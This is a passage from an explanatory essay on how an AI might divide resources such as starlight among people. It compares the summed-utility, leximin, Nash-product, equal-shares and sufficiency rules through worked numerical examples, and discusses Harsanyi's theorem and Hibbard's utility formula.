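Lottery studies provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, found that Swedes who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players, and the gain lasted more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

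Very rich people are hard to recruit for such studies. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), a self-published paper that was not peer-reviewed, Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups of 49 and 2,129 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the wealthy groups rated their life satisfaction at close to 6 out of 7, while people on low incomes averaged just above 4. This is again only a correlation, but it shows no sign of a plateau at the incomes most people have.

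These findings are compatible with the lottery answers. Investing $10 million at 4% would yield $400,000 a year, and happiness was still rising at incomes around that level. People may stop asking for more money before they reach the point where happiness stops rising with income.

But the logarithmic pattern can't continue indefinitely. An equal share of the Sun's output is about 44 doublings above today's average energy use per person. If incomes doubled that many times and each doubling added 1.2 points, happiness would rise by more than 50 points. The typical person in the study already scored above the middle of the scale, so a rise that large would go past the top. Either the curve flattens at some income far above any that researchers have examined, or people would become happier than the scale can record.

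Nor does happiness cover everything people want. Mira might want her search for proofs to continue even if it gave her no further pleasure.

### What money cannot yet buy

Bain and Bongiorno invited people to imagine an unrealistic life but let them ask only for money. Someone who chose $10 million was probably thinking of a good house, travel and security for the rest of an ordinary lifetime. If she then learned that she could have 10,000 healthy years, and wanted to spend $100,000 in each, she would need $1 billion, though her tastes would be as modest as before. Similarly, nobody in 1800 could have included antibiotics in the cost of an ideal life.

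If a superintelligence could alter people's minds, the answers would be an even less reliable guide. It might offer to expand someone's memory and curiosity, and she might then enjoy projects she can't yet imagine. It might also offer to cure the restlessness that makes her want more. Nobody knows which offer more people would accept, and the total that people wanted would depend partly on what the AI chose to offer them.

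### Three shapes of utility

How much people's wants conflict depends on how quickly the benefit of each additional unit falls. The table shows how much benefit the tenth, thousandth and millionth unit would add under three utility functions.

| Utility from x units | Tenth unit adds | Thousandth unit adds | Millionth unit adds | Total after a million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped: x up to 100, then always 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
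| Logarithmic: ln x | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| Linear: x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Only the pattern within each row of the table matters. Anyone's scale can be stretched, so the table doesn't show that the person with linear utility gets more out of life than the other two. The person with capped utility has a want that can be fully satisfied, and after her first 100 units, an AI could give everything else to other people without making her worse off. The person with logarithmic utility always benefits from more, but the millionth unit adds only about a hundred-thousandth as much as the tenth did. For the person with linear utility, losing the millionth unit is as bad as losing the tenth.

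An AI could tell the three apart by offering them gambles. Suppose each has 1,000 units and can exchange them for a coin toss that gives them either 10 or 2,000. The person with linear utility accepts, because the average is 1,005. The other two refuse, because falling to 10 units would hurt them far more than rising to 2,000 would help. If the outcomes are 900 and 1,200 instead, the person with logarithmic utility accepts as well, while the person with capped utility doesn't care either way.

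The difference between logarithmic and linear utility becomes enormous at astronomical scales. An equal share of the light from every galaxy within reach is about 66 doublings above an equal share of the Sun's light. For someone with logarithmic utility, moving from a share of the Sun to a share of all those galaxies would add only one and a half times as much utility as moving from today's energy use to a share of the Sun, while for someone with linear utility, the share of the galaxies would be worth about 10^20 times the share of the Sun.

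### Wishes that could grow without limit

Some wishes are much more likely than others to be linear, or close to it. The clearest selfish example is a longer life. Suppose Mira moves her mind into a computer that runs on 20 watts, as a brain does. Her equal share of the Sun's output for one second would power 73 million years of thought. Twice the energy would power twice as many years, and a thousand similar galaxies would last her about a thousand times as long as one. If people want energy in order to live longer, unequal shares of the universe would eventually mean unequal lifespans.

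This argument is weaker while the stars are still shining. During that time, Mira needs only 20 watts to stay alive, and a larger share wouldn't give her more calendar years, though it would let her think faster or have a larger mind. Her holdings would determine how long she lived only after the stars had burned out and she had to rely on stored energy, assuming she could store it for that long.

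Even then, the number of years might grow in proportion to energy without her utility doing so. She might run out of things she cared to do, or change so much that the person living the last million years had little in common with the one who asked for them. If she says she would always choose another good year, that shows only that her utility keeps rising. A better test is whether she would trade a guaranteed million years for a coin toss between dying at once and living slightly more than two million. Someone whose utility was linear in years would accept, but probably few people would.

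Descendants and copies could use up any amount of energy even if each of them wanted very little. If Tomas copied himself once a year and every copy did the same, then after 51 years, at 20 watts each, they would need almost all of his equal share of the Sun's power output. Ordinary families would take longer, but steady population growth would eventually have the same result, whatever claims the new people had.

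Keynes made fun of "purposive" people, who always care more about the distant results of their actions than about the present. Such a man, he wrote, doesn't love his cat but his cat's kittens, and not really the kittens but the kittens' kittens. Yet Keynes thought pursuing wealth for other people would remain reasonable after pursuing it for oneself had stopped being so. He was thinking of a time when some people would still be poor. If an AI had met everyone's needs, the people left to help would mostly be those who wanted more than they needed or who weren't yet born.

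Concern for people not yet born can produce a linear wish. Someone who believes that every additional happy life adds the same amount of good has as much reason to want energy for the trillionth life as for the first. This wish doesn't depend on her own comfort, and she may live very simply.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes bounded from unbounded views of how good the future could be. On a bounded view, there is a maximum value that any future can have, however large it is. For example, someone might hold that what matters is that the people who exist flourish and that great art and knowledge exist somewhere, so a second galaxy of the same things would add little. On an unbounded view, there is no maximum. The simplest example is the belief that every happy life counts equally.

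MacAskill suggests that when people imagine utopia, they picture a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of the things we now want. He thinks such a society might be only slightly better than the present, compared with the best future we could achieve. This is easy to accept if every happy life counts equally, because an ordinary utopia on one planet would contain only a tiny fraction of the happy lives that could exist. On a bounded view, which puts an upper limit on how good a future can be, the ordinary utopia might already be close to the best if that limit is low.

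The two kinds of view also differ in how easily people can compromise. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. Suppose Mira and Tomas have a million units between them. If each has a moral aim that 100 units would fully achieve, both can get all they want. If their aims are linear, and neither sees any value in what the other would build, each needs 900,000 units for a near-best future, so they can't both have one. An equal split gives each exactly half the value of the best future, which is just enough to count as mostly great.

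Some people answer that there will be little to fight over because selfish wants saturate early. On this view, even very demanding people would run out of things to want for themselves after using a minute fraction of the available resources, and the rest could go to other purposes. The arithmetic supports this view if the saturation point is low. Giving everyone now alive a million watts, the level Shulman imagined, would take one part in 46 billion of the Sun's output. The lottery answers also give the view some support, though people who want to live for as long as physics allows are an exception.

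But the reply applies only to selfish wants, and two people with linear moral aims could still disagree about how to use every remaining joule. The survey gives little idea of how common such aims are. Those who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, but they ranked helping no higher among their values than others did.

A small minority of people with unbounded wishes would be enough to keep the dispute over dividing resources going. The lowest proportion choosing the top prize in any country was 8%. If the same proportion of humanity had unbounded wishes, that would be more than 650 million people. They could use all the energy left over, however modest everyone else's wishes were, and how much each of them got would depend on the rule for dividing it.

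## Which rules could an AI use to divide what there is?

An AI could maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, raise the worst-off person first, maximise the product of utilities, or give everyone the same quantity. Computer scientists already write such rules into software for allocating kidneys and places in homeless shelters. Das observed in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2022) that most of these algorithms maximise the sum, while some maximise the lowest utility or the product. An AI could also bring everyone up to a threshold before deciding anything else, an approach called sufficiency.

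A small example makes the rules easier to compare. An AI has twelve units of a resource to divide among three people:

- A wants only two units. Her utility from x units is min(x, 2)/2, which climbs from 0 to 1 over the first two units and then stays there.
- B always gains from more, but each unit adds less than the one before. Her utility is ln(1 + x).
- C gains equally from every unit. Her utility is x.

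Suppose for now that one point of utility means the same for all three. The allocation (2, 5, 5) gives A two units and B and C five each.

### Maximise the sum

Under this rule the AI chooses the allocation with the highest value of

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where each u is one person's utility. In practice every unit goes to whoever gains most from it. C gains a full point from each unit, and A never gains more than half a point. B gains at C's rate only from the first sliver of a unit, and at a lower rate after that. The AI therefore gives C everything, (0, 0, 12), for a total of 12. A gets nothing, though two units would satisfy her completely, because the same two units are worth 2 points to C and 1 to her.

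The appeal of the rule is that a benefit counts for the same amount whoever receives it. But why add the benefits up, when there are other ways of combining them? Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the classic defenders of adding, gave almost no argument for it. The economist John Harsanyi provided one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Applied to an AI that serves a fixed group of people, his theorem has three premises:

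1. Each person ranks gambles consistently, so that she has a utility function and always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.
2. The AI ranks gambles in the same consistent way.
3. If nobody does worse with one gamble than with another, the AI ranks it at least as high. If somebody also does better, the AI ranks it higher.

The last premise is the Pareto principle applied to gambles. It implies that the AI must be indifferent between two gambles that give each person the same average utility, so the AI's own score, W, can depend only on the people's utilities. Now take a coin toss between two outcomes. Each person's utility from the toss is the average of her utilities in the two outcomes, and the AI's score for the toss must likewise be the average of its two scores. Only a straight-line formula turns averages into averages in this way, so

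W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where the a's are positive weights and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

An AI that multiplies people's utilities in each final outcome can choose a division that everyone likes less than an available alternative. Suppose Mira and Tomas each value the whole star at 1, nothing at 0, and half the star at only 0.4, because their machines run badly on half power. Both would rather toss a coin for the whole star, which is worth 0.5 on average to each of them, than split it. The AI scores the split at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and either result of the toss at 1 × 0 = 0, so it would impose the split. An AI that adds their utilities scores the split at 0.8 and the toss at 1, so it would choose the toss.

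Some people who think about AI have found this decisive. The post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The post argues that anyone who dislikes adding utilities had "better learn to like it", because any other rule could lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. On this view, a special bonus for equality is also a mistake, since people's dislike of risk already appears in their utility functions. Adding utilities would already give three people like B four units each.

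One reader replied that when a theorem has an unwelcome conclusion, it is sensible to ask which premise is wrong. Economists have been doing that for decades. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount that economists first acclaimed Harsanyi's work as pathbreaking, and that Amartya Sen later criticised it as hardly relevant to ethics.

The least controversial criticism is about the weights. Harsanyi noted that his premises leave them open, and Greaves accepts that Harsanyi proved at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. In the example, with weights of 3 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, the weighted sum is highest at (2, 5, 5). Every efficient division of the twelve units has the highest weighted sum, sometimes in a tie, under some set of positive weights, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out any of them. To reach (0, 0, 12), the AI's designers must add that it treats people alike, and must have a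 common scale on which to do so.

Sen argued that the numbers in the theorem may not measure well-being, a criticism the economist John Weymark developed. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". B's utility function describes how she chooses between gambles. Perhaps each unit adds as much to her well-being as it does to C's, and she merely dislikes risk. If so, total well-being is the same however the AI divides the units between B and C, but the sum of utilities is highest when C gets them all.

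Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words such as "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so he was free to give them one. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". But *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) gives some reason to think that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. It compares his theorem with another derivation of utilitarianism, which measures utility by the strength of people's preferences and doesn't use gambles. If both theorems hold, the two measures must coincide for everybody, and the paper traces this to that axiom. Even if Greaves is right about the words, an AI would have to pick a measure, and B's share depends on which it picks.

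Others reject the premise that the AI must rank gambles as a consistent individual would. A commenter on the CEV post imagined two agents, one who cares only about turning 90% of the universe into paperclips and one who cares only about turning 90% of it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. To leave neither worse off than fighting, an AI would have to toss a coin between them and prefer the toss to giving either one the universe. No consistent ranking of the kind Harsanyi assumed allows this, because the toss's score would be the average of the two outcomes' scores, which can't be higher than both. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise on similar grounds in 1967.

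In the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested letting a coin toss settle the AI's utility function. Each agent then has a 50% chance of getting the universe, and the AI is consistent afterwards. Although this would work in practice, the commenter found it unsatisfying because the people have to work out the fair outcome themselves and the AI merely carries it out.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that violates the Pareto premise only slightly must still be close to a weighted sum. A designer who wants a very different rule must either accept that the AI will sometimes overrule everybody by a wide margin or give up consistency.

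### Raise the worst-off first

The simplest version of this rule, maximin, tells the AI to make the lowest utility as high as possible:

maximise min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

A's utility reaches its maximum of 1 with two units. B needs 1.72 units to reach 1, and C needs one, for a total of 4.72. The other 7.28 units can't raise the lowest utility any further, so under maximin the AI may give them to anyone or throw them away.

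Sen (1974) set out a version that closes this gap. If the worst-off people in two distributions are equally well off, the AI compares the second worst-off, and so on upwards. Economists call this leximin. In the example, the AI leaves A at two units and raises B and C until both have a utility of 2.18, which gives an allocation of about (2, 7.8, 2.2). B gets far more than C because she needs more to reach the same utility.

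The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position. Harsanyi had earlier reached a different answer from much the same thought experiment, by assuming that people behind the veil would have an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise their average utility. Someone equally likely to be A, B or C expects 4 points from (0, 0, 12), but has two chances in three of getting nothing. From the leximin allocation she expects only 1.8, but she is sure of at least 1. Which allocation she should choose therefore depends on how much risk a person should take behind the veil.

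The rule now named after Rawls differs somewhat from the one he proposed. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that he gave priority to the least advantaged group as a whole, which includes more than the very worst-off people. He also measured people's positions by income, rights and opportunities, which he called primary goods, rather than by utility. If the AI measured the positions of A, B and C by the units they held, raising the worst-off first would give each of them four units.

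Das describes a related practice in hospitals, which commonly give donated organs to the sickest patients first, even when healthier patients would benefit more. They do this partly because people don't want to live in a society that might abandon them.

Yet absolute priority can take a great deal from others to help the worst-off very little. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that it leads to absurd decisions and discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate in any way, even people who are merely healthy or talented. Suppose that A's utility in the example keeps rising after it reaches 1, by a billionth of a point per unit. She is now the worst-off person the AI can still help, so it gives her all 7.28 remaining units, and the allocation becomes about (9.3, 1.7, 1.0). B loses six units so that A can have a benefit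 she would hardly notice. By the same reasoning, an AI with a whole star to hand out would use it all on one person whose suffering it could ease only slightly.

### Maximise the product

Here the AI chooses the allocation with the highest value of

u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

A single zero makes the product zero, so the AI never leaves anyone with nothing if it can avoid it. In the example, the product is highest at about (2, 3.4, 6.6), where the three utilities are 1, 1.49 and 6.58.

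This rule compares percentage changes in people's utility. Moving a little from C to B is worthwhile as long as B's utility rises by a larger percentage than C's falls. At 3.4 and 6.6 units, the two percentages are equal, at about 15% per unit. The AI leaves A's first two units alone because taking from them would lower her utility by 50% per unit.

The rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two rational people of equal bargaining skill would reach. He set each person's utility to zero at the point where they fail to agree, and left the scale otherwise free. He then imposed three conditions:

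1. They don't choose a deal if another would make both better off.
2. If their options are symmetrical, they gain equally.
3. If options that they wouldn't have chosen disappear, their choice stays the same.

Only the product meets all three conditions. To prove this, we first stretch the two utility scales so that the deal with the highest product is at (1, 1). No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of it with (1, 1) would produce a product above 1. Next, we add imaginary deals until the options form a symmetrical shape that still contains nothing adding up to more than 2. The first two conditions then force the choice of (1, 1). By the last condition, the choice stays at (1, 1) when we remove the imaginary deals and return to the original options.

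Nash illustrated this with two men, Bill and Jack, who barter small possessions. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 points to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so an AI maximising the sum would leave it with Bill. Their gains would then be 14 and 4, which lowers the product to 56. An extra point for Jack raises the product more than an extra point for Bill, because Jack's gain is smaller.

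The product depends heavily on where the AI sets zero. Suppose C already owns ten units. If the AI counts only what she gains from the division, she still receives 6.6 of the twelve. If it sets zero at owning nothing, her utility is 10 + x, and she receives about 3.9. Nash set zero at what each person would get if they failed to agree. That makes sense for predicting a bargain, but it is much more doubtful as a standard of fairness, because it gives more to someone who would do well without an agreement, perhaps by taking what she wanted.

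Other reasonable conditions lead to a different solution from Nash's. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, changed his conditions slightly and proved that only one solution, different from his, satisfies the new set. It gives each person the same fraction of the most she could have got. Extended to three people, it gives about (1.2, 3.6, 7.2) in our example. Everyone gets 60% of her maximum, which leaves A short of the two units that would satisfy her.

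Another objection, from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, is that splitting tokens can look wasteful when money is available. If Bob really gains much more from some tokens than Alice does, he could take them all and pay her. This is a good reason to let people trade after the division, though trade helps only those who have something to pay with.

### Give equal quantities

An AI can give everyone the same quantity without knowing anything about utility. It divides the twelve units as (4, 4, 4). A has no use for two of her units, and if the AI gives one to each of the others, the division becomes (2, 5, 5). In both divisions, nobody prefers another person's share to their own.

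*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) summarises the usual argument for equal shares. People have equal moral worth and decide together how to divide things, so nobody may impose a division that others have good reason to reject. Anyone who wants a larger share must justify it on grounds that everybody could accept. If nobody can, equal shares are the only option left. The argument seems strongest for things that nobody made, such as starlight. It is weaker for a house that someone built.

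Kuppler and colleagues also list the standard objections to equal shares. One is that equal shares may weaken people's incentive to produce. Rawls answered this by allowing inequalities that benefit the least advantaged, but these would be much less necessary if an AI did nearly all the producing. Another objection is that people who squander their shares would need constant topping up, but this applies only if the AI keeps restoring equality after the first division.

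The best-known objection to equality is levelling down. Someone who cares only about equality must prefer (1, 1) to (1, 10), though nobody is better off. Dividing resources into equal quantities largely avoids this problem as long as the AI distributes everything it has, but equalizing utilities does not. A's utility can't exceed 1, so to make all three utilities equal the AI would have to hold B and C to 1 and destroy 7.28 of the twelve units. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with indivisible goods. One person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. The only way to give both people something and make their utilities exactly equal is to give the third good to the first person and the first good to the second, for 35 each, and discard the second good. The sum of their utilities is highest when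 they get 80 and 40, and the lower of the two utilities is highest when they get 45 and 65.

Dividing resources into equal quantities ignores differences in need. If A required eight units of medicine to stay alive, she would die under (4, 4, 4) while C had energy to spare for her hobby. People can also want different things, so that identical bundles suit nobody well. Giving people equal budgets and letting them trade addresses the differences in wants, but someone with an expensive illness must still pay for treatment from a budget no larger than anyone else's.

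### Bring everyone to a threshold

People who favour sufficiency hold that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. Kuppler and colleagues describe a rule that gives someone resources if and only if she would otherwise fall below a minimum. On this view, inequality above the minimum does not matter, so the gap between a millionaire and a billionaire is not unjust.

Suppose the threshold is two units each. The AI uses six units to bring everyone up to it and has six left. Sufficiency doesn't determine how to divide those six, so the AI needs a second rule for the surplus. Without one, (2, 2, 8), (2, 8, 2) and (8, 2, 2) are equally acceptable, even though A can't use six of her eight units in the last division.

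If it then maximises the sum, C gets the whole surplus, and the result is (2, 2, 8) instead of (0, 0, 12), so the threshold makes maximising the sum tolerable. In this example, the threshold changes nothing if the AI raises the worst-off first, maximises the product or gives everyone equal quantities, because those rules already give everyone at least two units.

Even a sufficiency threshold of a million watts per person would use only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The sufficiency rule would determine who gets that fraction, and some other rule would have to divide the rest.

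A more demanding threshold would leave less. Kuppler and colleagues mention the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people should have enough to take part in society as equals, free from domination. How much they need for that depends on what others have. If C commanded the output of a star, A might need much more than food, shelter and two units of energy to be safe from her. On this view, large inequalities above the minimum could matter because they would raise the minimum.

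### What happens if C's numbers change

So far the example has assumed that a point of utility means the same for everyone. But, as with Tomas's √x and 2√x, C would make the same choices if her utility were 10x or x/10. Here are the results for all three versions, with A's unused units passed on under equal quantities:

| Rule | C's utility is x | C's utility is 10x | C's utility is x/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
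| Sum | (0, 0, 12) | (0, 0, 12) | (2, 9, 1) |
| Leximin | (2, 7.8, 2.2) | (2, 9.8, 0.2) | (1.8, 1.4, 8.8) |
| Product | (2, 3.4, 6.6) | (2, 3.4, 6.6) | (2, 3.4, 6.6) |
| Equal quantities | (2, 5, 5) | (2, 5, 5) | (2, 5, 5) |

Multiplying C's utility by ten doesn't change the allocation if the AI gives everyone equal quantities, because the AI then ignores utilities. It also doesn't change the allocation if the AI maximizes the product of utilities, because it multiplies every allocation's score by ten and leaves their order unchanged.

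Maximising the sum gives the same division after the tenfold increase only because C already had everything. When her utility is cut to a tenth, her share drops from twelve units to one. A reply under the CEV post suggests scaling down utility in this way for a utility monster, a being that gains so much from each unit that a sum-maximising AI gives it everything. Multiplying its utility by a small enough number solves the problem, but somebody has to choose that number.

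Leximin does the opposite, giving C less when she gains more from each unit. When her utility is 10x, a fifth of a unit brings her level with B, so she gets hardly any. When it is x/10, she gains little from each unit, so she gets most of the stock, and even A has to give up part of her two units.

### Why C takes everything under only one rule

B and C never have enough, because their utilities rise without limit. A larger stock shows more clearly how the rules treat them. With 1,200 units, the sum gives (0, 0, 1,200), the product about (2, 191, 1,007), leximin about (2, 1,191, 7), and equal quantities (2, 599, 599).

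An AI that maximises the sum gives each unit to the person for whom it adds the most. A unit given to C always adds 1, however much she already has, while a unit given to B adds less than 1 from the start. The AI therefore never has a reason to stop giving to C.

If the AI maximises the product of people's utilities, it gives the next unit to the person whose utility would rise by the largest percentage. C's second unit doubles her utility, but her thousandth adds only a tenth of a percent. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so C counts as if she gained less and less from each unit, even though she gains equally from every one. She still gets 55% of twelve units and 84% of 1,200, and her share would approach 100% as the stock grew, because B's utility levels off so much faster.

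Leximin restrains C much more strongly, because each unit that raises her utility also moves her further from being the worst off. But the resources she doesn't get mostly go to B, who needs 1,191 units to reach the level that C reaches with seven. So leximin favours the person who gains the least from each unit, provided she can still gain something, rather than restraining unbounded wishes as such. Of the four rules, only equal quantities gives B and C the same amount.

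### What if someone's utility is infinite?

C's utility has no upper limit, but it is never infinite. Twelve units give her 12 points. Suppose a fourth person, D, replaces her. D wants to live forever and regards this as infinitely better than any finite life. The AI can arrange it with one unit.

An AI that adds utilities gets an infinite sum if it gives D her unit, whether it shares the other eleven between A and B or destroys them. It therefore has no basis for preferring to share them, though sharing is obviously better. A one-in-a-billion chance of eternal life for D also has the same infinite expected utility as a certainty. And if somebody else would suffer infinitely from D's survival, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

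Harsanyi's premises exclude people like D. One of the consistency conditions he took from the economist Jacob Marschak is continuity, which says that if someone prefers P to Q and Q to R, some gamble between P and R must be exactly as good for her as Q. For D, no gamble between eternal life and immediate death is exactly as good as an ordinary long life. Any chance of eternal life, however small, makes the gamble better, and with no chance of it she gets immediate death, which is worse. Harsanyi called continuity "almost trivial", and for ordinary goods it is. But D's preferences violate it, so his theorem gives the AI no reason to add her utility to anyone else's.

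The product rule fails in the same way, and Nash avoided the problem by assuming that the available utilities were bounded. Leximin works better because it uses only the order of utilities. D is the worst-off person until she gets her unit and the best-off afterwards, so the AI gives her the unit and then turns to A and B. The rule of equal quantities is unaffected.

Uncertainty about physics can also introduce infinities, since the number of galaxies within reach might have no limit. An AI that assigned even a small probability to this would calculate an infinite average utility for C from any fixed share of the supply. A plan that gave her 1% would then score the same as one that gave her half.

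One remedy is to cap each person's utility. All sums are then finite, so the AI can compare them again. But the outcome can depend on where the cap is set. Suppose D's eternal life requires all twelve units instead of one. A and B could use those units to reach a combined utility of 1 + ln 11, or about 3.4. The AI would then give D everything if the cap is 4 and nothing if it is 3.

A ceiling also misrepresents people like C, whose utility was already finite. If the ceiling is 6, an AI that maximises the sum divides the twelve units as (2, 4, 6) and treats a seventh unit for C as worthless, though she would gladly take it. A curve that approaches the ceiling without reaching it avoids this, because C's utility keeps rising. But a curve that flattens makes her look more cautious than she is. C would choose a coin toss between nothing and twelve units over a certain 5.9 units, but the AI might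 choose the 5.9 units for her, even if the choice affected nobody else.

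## What would equal status in the AI's source code mean?

An AI that maximises the sum of utilities in the three-person example counts A's utility exactly as it counts C's, and then gives C all twelve units. Whether it has treated them as equals depends on what the word "equal" applies to. Designers who wanted to write equal status into an AI could write at least five different things:

| Reading | What the designers would write |
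|---|---|
| Anonymity | If two people exchange preferences, they exchange outcomes too. |
| Equal weight | Add up everyone's utility, or the same function of it, with the same multiplier for each person. |
| Equal votes | Compare options two at a time, give each person one vote, and choose the option that beats all the others. |
| Equal shares | Give each of n people 1/n of the stock. |
| Equal rights | Never leave anyone below a guaranteed position, the same for all, unless she agrees. |

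Anonymity is the weakest requirement. If B and C exchange utility functions, an AI that maximises the sum gives all twelve units to B instead of C, so that rule is anonymous. The product, leximin and equal quantities are anonymous too. Anonymity stops the designers from writing "give the star to Tomas", but they could still write "give the star to the tallest person" or "to whoever owns most of the company", since neither mentions a name. To exclude those rules, they must also restrict the facts the AI may consider, for example to people's preferences.

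Neither equal weight nor equal shares guarantees the other. The allocation (0, 0, 12) gives equal weight to everyone's utility but very unequal shares. The allocation (4, 4, 4) gives equal shares, but an AI that gave people equal weight would never choose it, because A can't use two of her units and moving them to B and C raises the total under any function that rises with utility.

Equal votes don't protect equal shares either. B and C would both vote for (0, 6, 6) over (4, 4, 4), which leaves A without even the two units she wants. But (0, 6, 6) would also lose a vote, because A and C prefer (1, 0, 11). A and B prefer (2, 5, 5) to that, and B and C prefer (0, 6, 6) to (2, 5, 5). Every division of the twelve units loses to some other division, so the designers would need another rule to pick one.

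*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers a powerful AI that goes by what billions of people would want on reflection. Whenever one option beat all the others, the AI would have to choose it. If 51% of people agreed on a favourite outcome, they would always get it, even if it was to divide the stars among themselves.

If three people share twelve units, a right to two units each would rule out (0, 6, 6) and (0, 0, 12). It would allow (2, 2, 8), even though the shares are unequal. A stronger version of equal rights gives each person a veto over the whole division. If the AI hands out nothing until all three agree, B and C can each hold out for nine units, and the AI may never distribute any.

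### Hibbard's formula

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out the equal-weight reading in detail. In the design that Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed, the AI starts with a list of people, D. It watches them for a period that its designers choose, and learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person. To judge a possible future, it lets the model of each person explore that future and asks for a number between 0 and 1. For young children, it asks the models of their parents. The score of the future is then

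U = [f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)] / |D|

where each u is one person's answer and |D| is the number of people on the list. Everyone has the same weight, 1/|D|, which for the whole of humanity is about one part in eight billion.

When the AI judges a possible future, it consults people as they are now, not as they would be in that future. Otherwise it could raise its score by altering people until they liked whatever it did.

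The function f rises more slowly as u increases, so a small improvement for someone who answers 0.2 counts for more than the same improvement for someone who answers 0.8. Hibbard compares this to progressive taxation. He chose f as a compromise between the plain average, which gives no priority to the worst-off, and the minimum, which he associated with Rawls. An AI that maximised the minimum would help only the least contented person, and even the most progressive societies don't limit their help to one person.

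The minimum also causes problems when somebody dies. If the AI counts a dead person as 0, nothing it does for anyone else can raise the minimum. If it drops the dead from the calculation, it can raise its score by letting the least satisfied person die. With the flattened average, it can count the dead as 0 and still have a reason to help everybody else.

Hibbard contrasts this with an AI that serves private owners. Its score would be

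U = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where the c's add up to 1 and might be proportional to the number of shares each person owns. Suppose Mira owns 70% of the company and Tomas 30%. If both have a utility of √x, the AI gives Mira about 84 of the star's 100 units and Tomas 16, and anyone without shares gets nothing. Hibbard warns that unequal weights will create extreme inequality. That is plausible, but equal weights don't prevent it, since they are also what produced (0, 0, 12).

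The inequality of the result depends on f. The table applies several choices of f to the utilities in the three-person example. In every row each person has a weight of one third.

| f(u) | Allocation | Which rule it matches |
|---|---|---|
| u | (0, 0, 12) | the sum |
| √u | (2, 1.8, 8.2) | between the sum and the product |
| ln u | (2, 3.4, 6.6) | the product |
| −1/u | (2, 5.3, 4.7) | between the product and leximin |
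| −1/u¹⁰⁰ | (2, 7.8, 2.2) | leximin, to one decimal place |

The last function in the table flattens so sharply that a small gain for someone whose utility is 1 counts about 10³⁰ times as much as the same gain for someone whose utility is 2. The AI therefore focuses almost entirely on the worst-off person.

Hibbard's conditions exclude some of these functions. The slope of his f must decrease everywhere, which rules out u, and its values must stay between 0 and 1, which rules out ln u. But his conditions allow functions arbitrarily close to these. For example, they allow u^0.999, which gives C almost everything.

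His limit of 0 to 1 on people's answers considerably narrows the differences between the allocations. Suppose A, B and C each answer 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting all twelve units. The sum then gives (2, 3.7, 6.3), the product (2, 3.4, 6.6) and leximin (1.2, 3.6, 7.2). C's allocation varies by less than one unit, whereas on the original scales it ranged from 2.2 to 12. In this example, the choice of scale matters more than the choice of f.

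### Putting people on a common scale

An equal multiplier means nothing unless the numbers it multiplies are comparable. People's choices don't make them comparable, as Tomas's √x and 2√x show. Hibbard concedes that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values". He adds them anyway because an AI that couldn't combine people's values would have to serve one person, who would become a dictator.

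He likens his 0-to-1 limit to "one person, one vote", but limiting the ratings doesn't give people equal influence. Someone who rates every future between 0.4 and 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale. Normalising by range would correct this by rescaling each person's ratings so that her worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the philosophers Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for equalising the variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a person's scores from their mean, so it depends on all the options, not just the two extremes. The article is mostly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they expect the arguments to apply to comparisons between people too.

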